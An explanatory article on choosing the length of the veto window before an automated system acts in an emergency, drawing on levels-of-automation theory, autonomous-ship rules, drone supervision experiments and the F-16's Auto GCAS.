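# How long an automated system should wait before acting in an emergency

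## The window before an automatic action, and how its length can be worked out

Some automated systems detect an emergency, warn a person, wait for a limited time and then act. Designers of aircraft, trains, cars, reactors, weapons, medical devices and software agents have all had to choose how long to wait. The wait has to be long enough to give the person a real chance to stop a mistaken action, but short enough that the system acts before the emergency has run its course. Airliner take-off is a simple example because the whole emergency lasts a few seconds.

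When an engine fails during the take-off run, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed. At V1 or above, the rule is to continue, climb out and return for an emergency landing. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, if an engine failure alert comes on just before V1, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise it, work out what has happened, judge whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles of all the engines. After that, the aircraft is past V1 and may not have enough runway left to stop. The alert may also be false, in which case a crew that reacts perfectly will abandon a sound take-off at high speed. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, built a mathematical model of this case to find out whether the pilot or a computer should have the authority to decide.

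If the computer could close the throttles itself, it could wait for the pilot's approval, act at once, or announce that it was about to stop the aircraft and do so unless the pilot cancelled. The third option is a timed intervention, an automatic action that starts after a set or computed time unless a person cancels it, takes over or answers. The intervention window is the time between the announcement and the action, and a veto is a cancellation within that window. A nuisance activation is an action that the person judges unnecessary or too early. No experiment seems to have varied the length of the intervention window in an emergency and measured trust, perceived control and outcome together, so most claims about how the length affects them are inferred from similar situations.

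### The veto on the scale of automation

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed computer-aided control of remote underwater vehicles and set out ten levels at which a person and a computer might divide a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 and 3 the computer offers a full set of options or a shortlist. At levels 8 and 9 the person learns of an action only on request or at the computer's discretion, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. A timed intervention belongs in the middle of the scale, where the levels differ mainly in what happens if the person doesn't respond.

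| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | No action follows |
| 5 | Suggests an action and carries it out on approval | No action follows |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | The action starts when the time runs out |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out | The action starts; the person knew beforehand but had no veto |
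| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |

Level 6.5 was added to the scale later. In *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), Inagaki (2018) recalls that he and his colleagues found in 1998 that the scale lacked a level between 6 and 7 that was important in both theory and practice.

At level 5, management by consent, the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes. If a pilot doesn't respond because they are busy, confused or unconscious, the system does nothing at level 5 and acts at level 6, whatever the pilot would have chosen. A person can also face a deadline with no automatic action after it. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to begin within five seconds, but the equipment cannot move the controls, so Inagaki puts it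 at level 4.

The wording of level 6 has changed over the years in a way that affects how long the window must be. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to the original three-page table, which later writers usually condense to a list of ten lines. In the original, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the condensed list the human gets "a restricted time to veto". A window too short to use would therefore count as level 6 under the condensed wording but not under the original. The paper also notes that the table has entries for requesting, approving and starting an action but none for stopping one, even though "in plenty of time to stop it" presupposes a person who is watching and can intervene.

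This ambiguity may explain a disagreement over who is in charge at level 6. Inagaki holds that the human keeps final authority only up to level 5, and he assigns level 6 to the fighter aircraft system that pulls up when the pilot does not respond to a warning. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (MASS stands for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship), count the human as effectively in control up to level 6. Either view can be correct, depending on how long the window is. If an attentive operator has a minute to cancel, level 6 is close to level 5. If the window is half a second, level 6 is effectively level 6.5, because hardly anyone can read a message, judge it and press a button in that time.

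So the level number doesn't specify the length of the veto window, which a designer has to choose. Johnson and colleagues also object that later researchers applied the scale to whole systems and treated it as a ranking, although Sheridan and Verplank meant it for "a single elemental decisive step". Shneiderman (2020) proposes replacing the scale with two dimensions, the degree of automation and the degree of human control, and aiming for a high value on both. Lengthening a veto window increases human control without changing the degree of automation.

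Asking for consent adds to an operator's workload at the worst moment. Inagaki quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on automated aids for pilots, who argued that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it, and that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task alone. Inagaki and two colleagues also compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency, in which the coolant flow in a particular pipe must be shut off after a steam generator tube ruptures. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental workload on the operator. This is some evidence for using a veto rather than an approval step, though the simulation leaves out the possibility that operators will resent the machine or come to depend on it.

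### What the person is supposed to do with the time

Designers give people time for four purposes, and a length that suits one can be useless for another.

When the window is there to allow a veto, the person compares the announced action with the situation and cancels it if it looks wrong. Cancelling takes only a small movement, often a single button press, so nearly all the time goes into judging the action.

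Taking over requires much more of a person. A takeover request is a signal to resume control within a limited time, and the person must work out what is happening and then steer, brake or navigate. This is a form of traded control, in which person and machine do the same task at different times, whereas in shared control they do it together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. The paper also notes that control can pass from the driver to the automation. The driver may switch the automation on with a button, but in time-critical conditions it may activate by itself and override the driver, as automatic emergency braking does.

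The waiting period can also be used to check whether the person is conscious. Any answer shows that they are, and the system treats silence as a sign of incapacity. However, a conscious person may also fail to answer because they did not hear the signal.

The remaining purpose is to let a person undo the action afterwards. The machine acts first, and the person can reverse the action until its effects become permanent. This works for a car's brakes, which can be released, but not for an interceptor missile, which can't be called back. Where reversal is easy and complete, the machine can act without waiting.

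The wording of an alert can change the arrangement between person and system even when the number of seconds stays the same. Inagaki (2016) gives several versions of a ten-second message from an automated system nearing the limit of the conditions it was designed for. One states only that those conditions will end in ten seconds, which he classes as level 4. Another asks the person to take over within ten seconds, which he classes as level 5. In a further version, the system announces that it will switch itself off, a consequence of not responding that the first message does not mention.

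### From the onset of the hazard to the harm

Events in an emergency follow a fixed order: the hazard begins, a sensor detects it, an alert sounds, the person responds or fails to, the machine acts and, if nothing has worked, the harm occurs. The window is the time between the alert and the machine's action. Suppose the harm would come 20 seconds after the hazard begins, the alert sounds at 5 seconds, and the machine's action needs 6 seconds to take effect. The machine must start by second 14, so the window can be at most 9 seconds long. If a person acting by hand would need 8 seconds to achieve the same result, that person must start by second 12, which is 7 seconds after the alert. This is the response deadline, the latest point at which a person's action can still prevent the harm. During the last 2 seconds of a 9-second window, the person can still cancel the machine's action but is too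 late to prevent the harm by hand.

The window would be longer if the machine's action took effect faster or the sensor raised the alert sooner. Physical limits often prevent a faster effect. In power stations and chemical plants, many minutes or hours may pass between a control action and most of its effect, according to a text from the National Academies Press. An earlier alert is generally based on weaker evidence, so more of the alarms will be false.

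Researchers on autonomous ships have turned this timeline into a rule. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, define two quantities. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Their response deadline, T_DL, is a duration: the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The ship may run without a person at the controls only if

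T_DL > T_MR.

They give rough response times of about a minute for a crew member who is awake but busy with something else, and about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew that has to get up and assemble at the controls. In their later paper, Rødseth and Wennersberg cite driving experiments in which seven seconds may be enough for a safe takeover, and they think an operator in a shore control room would need somewhat less than a minute. Moving the operator from ship to shore changes only the value of T_MR in the rule.

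The rule requires the automation to calculate its own deadline. Rødseth and colleagues distinguish a system that can keep control for some time but cannot calculate how long from one that can calculate the time and warn the operator. With the first, the operator has to stay close and judge when it is safe to walk away. Only the second allows the operator to sleep, and it must stop well short of the limits of its competence to leave enough time for a handover. Rødseth and Wennersberg contrast this with the car industry's practice of specifying the conditions under which an automated system can drive, which they take to imply that the driver must attend as soon as the car leaves those conditions. A 20-minute deadline would be absurd on a motorway, but they think it may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a long-range radar.

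The rule is a good test of whether a handover can be safe, but it helps much less when harm is 9 seconds away and some people need 15 seconds to respond. The inequality then fails, and the designer still has to decide whether the machine should act, and after how long. The rule also treats response time as a single maximum, although real response times vary and some are much longer than most, and it does not account for false alarms.

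### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model can include both. Its figures are all invented for illustration. A machine detects an emergency, announces its action, waits w seconds and then acts unless someone vetoes. Response times are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so most people answer fairly quickly and a few take very long. The median is 6 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. F(w) is the share of people who respond within w seconds.

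Of all alarms, 30% are false. A false action costs 20 units, and a person who responds in time cancels 80% of false actions. In a real emergency each second of delay costs 0.5. The expected cost per alarm then has three parts:

- Delay matters only in the 70% of alarms that are real, so it costs 0.7 × 0.5 × w = 0.35w.
- False actions would cost 0.3 × 20 = 6 if nobody ever cancelled one.
- Vetoes save 80% of that 6 whenever the person responds in time, which is 4.8F(w).

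Expected cost = 0.35w + 6 − 4.8F(w).

For the right-hand column of the table, suppose that people who respond in time also wrongly cancel 5% of the real interventions, and that each such mistake causes a loss of 100. This adds 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 × F(w) = 3.5F(w).

| Window (s) | Share who respond in time | Expected cost | Expected cost with wrong vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 6.65 | 6.9 |
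| 6 | 50% | 5.7 | 7.45 |
| 8.5 | 76% | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 97% | 6.6 | 10.0 |

With the middle column of costs, the best window is about 8.5 seconds. A 3-second window is worse than none, because it delays the machine by 3 seconds in every real emergency and only one person in twelve can respond in that time. Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting at once only if the window is between about 5 and 13 seconds. Giving 95% of people time to respond would take about 13.7 seconds, at an expected cost of 6.2, which is more than the cost of acting at once. With these numbers, giving nearly everyone time to respond conflicts with keeping the expected cost down.

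If people wrongly veto 5% of real interventions, the saving from a timely response falls from 4.8 to 1.3, every second of waiting does more harm than good, and the best window is zero. Even at an error rate of about 1.3%, acting at once is as good as waiting for the best window. This is because wrongly cancelling a rescue is five times as harmful as a false action.

The share of false alarms matters just as much. If we again ignore wrong vetoes and lower the false share from 30%, a window of any length stops being worthwhile at about 26%. The crash of a Boeing 757 into terrain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 illustrates the extreme case. The pilots pulled up as soon as they heard a ground-proximity alert, but the speed brakes they had extended during the descent were still out. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine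 anyone wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. If such an action is almost never wrong, a chance to veto it would prevent almost no errors.

The model is crude in ways that would matter to a designer. It assumes that every second of delay does the same harm, whereas the harm may be slight until the last moment for effective action and enormous after it. It assumes that people respond at the same speed however long the window is, although a visible countdown may make them hurry and perhaps make mistakes. It also treats each alarm separately. A person who has experienced several nuisance activations may cancel the next action on reflex or switch the system off, and the figure of 20 would have to include that too.

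### Trust, reliance and the feeling of control

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) adopts the definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It notes that where nothing is uncertain or nothing is at stake, certainty and control take the place of trust. An effective veto therefore changes what trust is needed for, because someone who can always stop the machine risks little by letting it start.

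Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues find that people have limited insight into their own attitudes, that occasional ratings miss how trust rises and falls during an interaction, and that many research teams use their own unvalidated scales. Physiological measures such as brain activity don't rely on introspection, but they are still unproven. Behaviour is easier to observe, but it is not the same thing as trust.

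Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act without stepping in. The obvious measure of it for a timed intervention, the share of actions that people leave alone, can be badly misleading, because a person who lets a 2-second window pass may have trusted the machine or may still have been reading the message. In the worked example, half of all people have not responded after 6 seconds, whatever they think of the machine. An experiment that shortened the window would therefore record fewer vetoes, which could be misread as more reliance. To distinguish trust from lack of time, the experimenter has to record late attempts to cancel and ask people afterwards what they had meant to do.

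Perceived control is a person's belief that they could change what the system does. An experimenter can measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I could have stopped it", and can compare the answers with actual control, which is the share of attempted vetoes that arrive before the action starts. The two can differ. For example, a large cancel button beside a countdown might give people a strong feeling of control even when the countdown is too short for most people to press it in time.

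People can rely on an automated system too much in two ways. Complacency means monitoring the system less than its error rate warrants. Experimenters test for it by tracking where people look and by planting failures to see how many they catch. Automation bias means accepting the system's output in place of one's own check. People showing this bias follow a wrong output despite the evidence in front of them, or miss something they would otherwise have found because the system did not flag it. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), describes how warnings installed as a backup for pilots became their main source of alerts after long reliable service. In two airliner accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check that they had configured the aircraft for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Billings says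 only that reliance on usually dependable equipment may have affected the crews' behaviour, and two accidents are too few to support a stronger claim.

Both habits contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise a process perform worse when they have to step in than people who have been running it by hand. This is partly because supervisors lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The loss is common but not inevitable. De Winter and colleagues cite studies in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive and use the attention that the automation frees. Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer not to depend on attentiveness. They advise against having one operator watch one ship on which almost nothing happens, and would rather let the operator do other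 work until an alert comes, provided the alert leaves enough time to respond.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce out-of-the-loop performance problems. A veto seems poorly suited to this, because Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop performance, along with watching for a critical event. A person holding a veto may have done nothing for hours before the message appears. The response times used in a calculation like the one above should therefore come from people in that situation, since volunteers waiting for a signal will probably respond faster.

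## Laboratory studies of supervisors who can overrule an automatic action

No published experiment seems to have tested how the length of a veto window, the time a supervisor has to cancel an automatic action, affects people in an emergency. Such an experiment could give different groups of supervisors 5 seconds, 15 seconds or a minute, make some of the actions wrong, and compare trust, perceived control and mistakes across the groups. Driving-simulator studies vary the time drivers have to take over, not the time to veto an action. The nearest laboratory experiment used a single window of 30 seconds. Other studies have varied how long people wait for a machine or recorded when they choose to step in, and their results help predict the effects of a longer or shorter window.

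### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe an experiment at MIT in which one person supervised four simulated drones. The drones had 30 minutes to attack 19 targets. Each target had a 10-second slot for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second slot for firing it. The plan changed 7 times in a low-tempo session and 13 times in a high-tempo one, as new targets and danger zones appeared or headquarters withdrew a target that a drone was due to attack.

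Twelve people took part, nine of them air force officers or officer trainees. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed one session at each tempo. Three people worked at each of four levels of automated help.

| Name | Level on the ten-level scale | Help with the schedule | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of times and next actions | The person |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline | The person |
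| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and advice to postpone particular targets | The person |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline | The computer, unless the person vetoes |

At the super-active level, a box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the drone armed or fired. The box named the target and the action and showed a countdown, and the operator could click it to cancel. It did not show whether headquarters had withdrawn the target. The operator learned that from a red chat message with a sound, and so had to connect a message in one part of the display with a countdown in another.

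Mitchell and colleagues scored each session out of 1,000, with points for destroying targets and checking the damage, and penalties for mistakes. Scores averaged 734 and ranged from 122 to 1,000. They were clearly lower at the high tempo, but the differences between levels of help were just short of statistical significance. The super-active operators did best, though their lead was significant only over the active group at the high tempo.

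Their lead also depends on the penalty for a wrong strike. The penalty for destroying a withdrawn target was 45 points, which is as much as an average target earned and roughly 5% of the maximum. Someone who thinks bombing friendly forces is much worse than missing a target would want a heavier penalty, and might then rank the four levels differently.

The operators destroyed eight withdrawn targets, one at the low tempo and seven at the high tempo. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a journal article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell treat the wrong strikes at the super-active level as evidence of automation bias. They think these operators were content to let the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders.

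The evidence for this is weak. The manual operators, who had no automatic firing to rely on, destroyed more withdrawn targets than any other group, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Each level offered only about 15 opportunities for the mistake, because three people each had nominally two at the low tempo and three at the high tempo. An experimenter would need about 200 opportunities at each level to reliably distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%.

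Lack of time may explain some of the errors instead. In discussing the manual group, Mitchell and colleagues note that an order to spare a target usually arrived shortly before the drone was due to fire. The same would apply to people with a veto. If the order came 10 seconds before firing, an operator had 10 seconds to act on it, even though the countdown had started at 30. Starting the countdown earlier would not have helped, because people can't use a veto window until they have the information that shows the action is wrong.

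The super-active operators correctly cancelled an action in 13 cases. They used the veto box in five, and in the other eight they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and were not just clicking boxes by reflex. An experimenter who counted only veto clicks would have missed those eight cancellations.

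The super-active operators also had the highest ratings for awareness of the current situation, which seems to conflict with the idea that a veto leaves people less aware of what is happening. But part of that rating was based on how long drones circled uselessly over targets that they had missed or no longer had to attack. A computer that fires on schedule will miss fewer targets, so it could improve the rating even if the operator noticed nothing. Cummings and Mitchell say the awareness results came from the operators' answers to chat questions, but Mitchell and colleagues report that the team had dropped those answers because they didn't match observers' ratings.

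Automating the arming and firing did not clearly free operators' attention for other tasks. The super-active operators took as long as the manual ones to answer chat questions from their commanders, and longer than the passive and active groups. Across the whole experiment, an answer took about 37 seconds on average, which is longer than the veto window, but the questions needed some working out and had the lowest priority.

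Drones also lost an average of 264 seconds per session to problems the operator had not noticed, compared with 82 seconds while the operator planned and gave instructions and 35 seconds waiting while the operator attended to another drone. This suggests that when a supervisor can veto an automatic action, a conspicuous announcement may help more than a few extra seconds of countdown.

Some operators became overloaded at the high tempo. Cummings and Mitchell describe one who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, and another who tried to manage all four and missed six. Two people are too few to establish which strategy is better, but they illustrate how overload can make veto counts harder to interpret. An overloaded person may let one countdown run out to deal with another, and that decision about priorities has little to do with trust.

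A designer might hope to relieve the pressure by letting people ask for more time. The operators in this experiment had such an option, because they could ask headquarters to postpone a target. The chance of approval was

1 − e^(−t/450),

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. This gives about 86% with 15 minutes to go and about 6% with 30 seconds to go. Participants knew that early requests did better, though they did not know the formula. Even so, people in the active group often kept asking until the last moment and neglected the other drones meanwhile. Mitchell and colleagues blame this habit for the group's poor scores. A button for extending a veto window could have the same drawback if people spend the window trying to lengthen it.

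### Approval compared with a veto

The MIT experiment cannot show whether a veto works better than approval, because it did not include level 5, at which the computer waits for permission to fire. Mitchell and colleagues left that level out as too similar to the ones they included. They nevertheless liken the active level to management by consent, as do Cummings and Mitchell. But operators at the active level armed and fired by hand, and the computer proposed only changes to the timetable, so their poor scores are weak evidence of what happens when a machine asks for approval.

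In other drone experiments, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception, with one person controlling up to four drones. According to a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, operators performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more under management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell are more cautious about the same research, reporting that the first study favoured consent but a later one found no difference.

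Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone checks, because people can, out of habit, approve a plan just as they can let a veto window pass. Cummings and colleagues also describe a system that proposed attack plans for a person to accept or reject. Its developers reported that operators had slipped into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and that attacks on things that were not targets increased at higher levels of automation.

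The extra work of giving approval grows with the number of drones, and Cummings and colleagues warn that it can overwhelm one person in charge of several. But in the same review they call a veto dangerous in military command, where the situation is highly uncertain and an operator who relies too much on the computer may let a serious mistake through.

### Judgement under a countdown

A countdown puts people under time pressure, which can affect their judgment as well as whether they finish in time. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that time pressure and the stress it causes lead people to attend to fewer cues, consider fewer alternatives, rely on rules of thumb and stick with their first choice. The stress can begin well before a deadline because people anticipate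 it. Experience helps, since experts often have rules of thumb that work well under uncertainty.

Evidence-accumulation models offer an explanation for the loss of accuracy. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence for and against each answer and decides when the balance reaches a threshold. Neerincx and colleagues suggest that a deadline may lower the threshold, so that people decide sooner and on less evidence. In the simplest version of the model, with two answers and no initial leaning towards either, the odds of a correct answer are

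odds = e^(2va/s²),

where v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, s is the amount of noise and a is the distance to the threshold. Halving a therefore takes the square root of the odds. Someone who would be right 99 times out of 100 has odds of 99 to 1. If they settle for half as much evidence, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and their error rate rises from 1% to about 9%. In return they decide in a little over 40% of the time.

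A change of that size could make a veto window harmful. In the earlier worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if people wrongly cancelled fewer than about 1.3% of real interventions. At 9%, the average timely response would do more harm than good. If a short countdown makes people less accurate, very short windows are even worse than the example suggested.

A veto also differs from the two-choice tasks that these models usually describe, because a person who has not answered can let the countdown run out, and the machine then acts. A short window may therefore lead some people to veto hastily and leave others silent and still undecided. These two problems are hard to fix together, because asking people to confirm a veto would catch some hasty ones but leave even less time for anyone still undecided.

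### Waiting for a slow partner

Lengthening a veto window also makes people wait longer for the machine to act, and waiting can affect trust. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) tested this with a task that involved naming the emotion on a photographed face. For each face, a partner announced how long it would need to answer, from 1 to 20 seconds. The participant then chose to leave the question to the partner or answer it themselves. Each participant did this 40 times and rated their trust in the partner on a seven-point scale along the way. In the online version, the partner was supposedly an AI, a robot or another person, but there was no partner, and the computer chose the waits at random.

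Longer waits were associated with lower trust and less reliance. In the online experiment, which analysed data from 89 people, the standardised coefficients were −0.73 for trust and −0.72 for reliance, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Maehigashi and Yamada then repeated the task with a small robot sitting in front of the participant. The 17 students in that analysis showed the same pattern much more weakly, with coefficients of −0.26 for trust and −0.39 for reliance. Part of the difference may arise because Maehigashi and Yamada averaged the results over groups of people before fitting the relationship, with about 15 people per group online and about four face to face. Averaging over more people removes more of the individual variation, which makes the relationship look stronger.

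These results don't mean that a longer veto window would lower trust. Participants could not use the partner's delay to check or cancel its answer, and they could avoid the delay by doing the task themselves. During a veto window, by contrast, the machine has already selected an action, and the delay gives the person a chance to stop it. The participants also never saw the partner's answers, so they had little besides the announced wait to judge it by, and they may have taken a long wait as a sign of a weak partner or a hard question. The face task also involved no danger, so the participants lost only time when an answer was slow.

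Part of a veto window can still feel like waiting for a slow partner. If a person realises 4 seconds into a 20-second countdown that the emergency is real and the announced action is right, the remaining 16 seconds only delay the action, and the results on waiting suggest that they might lower trust. The same 16 seconds are useful to someone who is still unsure. A designer could add a button that starts the action at once, so that people who are sure can end the wait without shortening it for people who are not. If the person did nothing, the countdown would still run to its end. However, a person in a hurry might press the new button when they meant to cancel.

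### When supervisors choose to step in

People may also become more inclined to intervene the longer they watch. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor video feeds from three, five, seven or nine automated cars in a simulation and to call in a remote driver when a car seemed stuck. A timer showed how long each car had been stationary, and a text message gave a reason for the stop. The border of each video was green while the car was moving, amber once it had been stationary for 10 seconds, and red when the car could not determine whether it would be able to move on.

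In each 15-minute session, Bogg and Birrell withheld the amber border from one long stop. People stepped in more often, whether or not a car needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more of the cars that did. They attribute this to the tension that an unresolved stop creates and to a general preference for doing something over watching.

The meaning of the colours may be a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that amber marked a stop the car predicted would be temporary, so the colour probably reassured them. Without it, the border presumably stayed green, the colour for a moving car, even though the car could stand still for most of a minute. People could reasonably take that for a fault. The stop without an amber border was also always that car's last stop of the session, so tiredness or practice may have contributed.

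Participants intervened more often during longer stops, with a correlation of 0.83 between the length of a stop and the share of people who stepped in. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Those stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the boarding was going, so the lack of information may have mattered as much as the length. Participants called a driver in 92% of the cases where the car asked for help, and left the car alone in 94% of the cases where it did not.

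This suggests that people may cancel actions during a long countdown with no new information that they would have allowed during a shorter one. The inference is loose, because these participants were watching cars that had stopped, not machines that were about to act. If it holds, wrong vetoes might be most common in very short windows, because of haste, and in very long ones, because of growing doubt. Updating the message during the countdown, for example to show that a second sensor has confirmed the emergency, might reduce the doubt.

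Experience also seems to affect when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch the same recording of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Jiang and colleagues timed each intervention relative to when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds.

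The 11 novices intervened earliest, and at similar times. The 11 people with intermediate experience and the five with substantial experience waited longer and acted closer to the point of failure. Jiang and colleagues think that familiarity with robots made these two groups more willing to let the robot correct the problem itself. The most experienced group was small, and the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent although each person made four, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance level of about 0.006 suggests.

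If the same habits carry over to a veto, novices will tend to cancel early and experienced operators will use more of the window to see how the situation develops. A designer who sets the window's length from tests on novices could then give experienced operators less time than they prefer. But experienced operators may recognise a wrong action sooner, and the tunnel experiment did not measure when people first noticed a problem. In an emergency, experienced operators could also wait too long and miss the response deadline.

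### The feeling of being in control

A veto window might make people feel in control even if they rarely use it. Psychologists study a closely related experience, the sense of agency, or the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) worry that drivers who lose this feeling may disengage from driving and rely too heavily on the automation.

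Research on the sense of agency leads to different predictions about how people feel when they could have vetoed an action but didn't. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares it with sensory feedback, and a match produces a sense of agency. Someone who lets a countdown run makes no movement, so the model gives no reason to expect much sense of agency, however long the window is. But Wen and colleagues also describe evidence that people feel strong agency when they achieve a goal, even if the details of the movement do not match their prediction. A person who reads the announcement, agrees with the action and decides not to cancel it might therefore feel partly responsible for the result, provided they have enough time to decide before the machine acts. If this is right, the sense of agency should grow with the length of the window until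 most people have time to judge the action, and extra seconds should add little after that.

This prediction would be hard to test because a common indirect measure of agency, intentional binding, requires people to act. They press a key, hear a tone about a quarter of a second later, and use a rotating clock hand to report when each happened. When they feel that they caused the tone, they judge the key press to be later and the tone earlier than they really were. An experimenter could adapt this for people who press a cancel button, but not for people who let the machine act, since they press nothing.

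Questionnaires, the remaining measure, can also mislead. Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even when they feel the same about them. Someone who tried windows of 5, 15 and 30 seconds might report more control with the longer ones simply because the difference was obvious. An experimenter could avoid this by giving each participant only one length of window, but would then need many more participants than the 12 who supervised the drones at MIT.

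## Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves at the last second

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft when the pilot has less than one second left to avoid the ground. Its engineers chose the timing by having pilots dive at the ground and recording when they pulled up. These tests measured how long pilots were willing to wait before acting themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about veto windows. The pilots had no countdown to cancel, whereas the operators in the MIT drone experiment had up to 30 seconds to stop an automatic action.

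Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes account for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, which became the first aircraft to get the system in September 2014. The US Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

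### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, trace the development of Auto GCAS from 1984 and describe how it works:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground ahead, allowing for the way the aircraft is manoeuvring.
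4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The timing depends on the available reaction time, which is how much longer the aircraft can stay on its present path before a recovery would no longer clear the ground. This is less than the time to impact, because the recovery itself uses up height. For a dive towards flat ground, a rough formula is

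available reaction time = [h − V²(1 − cos γ)/(4g)] / (V sin γ),

where h is the height, V the speed, γ the dive angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. The term V²(1 − cos γ)/(4g) is the height lost in the pull-up. It contains 4g because about one of the five g only holds the aircraft up against gravity, leaving four to bend its path. The formula ignores the time needed to roll level and build up the pull. The table applies it to two invented dives at 450 knots.

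| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height with half a second left | Time to impact from that height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 600 ft | 790 ft | 2.1 s |
| 60° | 2,240 ft | 2,570 ft | 3.9 s |

The two dives show why a fixed trigger height works badly. A system that always acted at 2,570 feet would be just in time for the steep dive but about 5 seconds early for the shallow one. Earlier systems used height, and Niedober and colleagues describe the change to time as new. But according to Air Force Magazine, the managers of another fighter, the F-22, kept a preset altitude and adopted only the automatic recovery manoeuvres.

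### Why avoiding nuisance comes before saving the aircraft

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority. The system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions with the ground.

It makes sense to put preventing a crash last, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and then it can't save anyone. Suppose the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots never switch it off, and engineers could raise the figure to 100% by making it act earlier. More people would die after the change if annoyed pilots then switched the system off on more than 2% of the flights that would crash without it. Nuisance activations are also most likely when pilots are flying low among hills, where they most need the protection.

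The first principle covers activations that create a danger, such as a sudden 5 g pull-up into the path of another aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore began combining Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft, which can choose among nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down.

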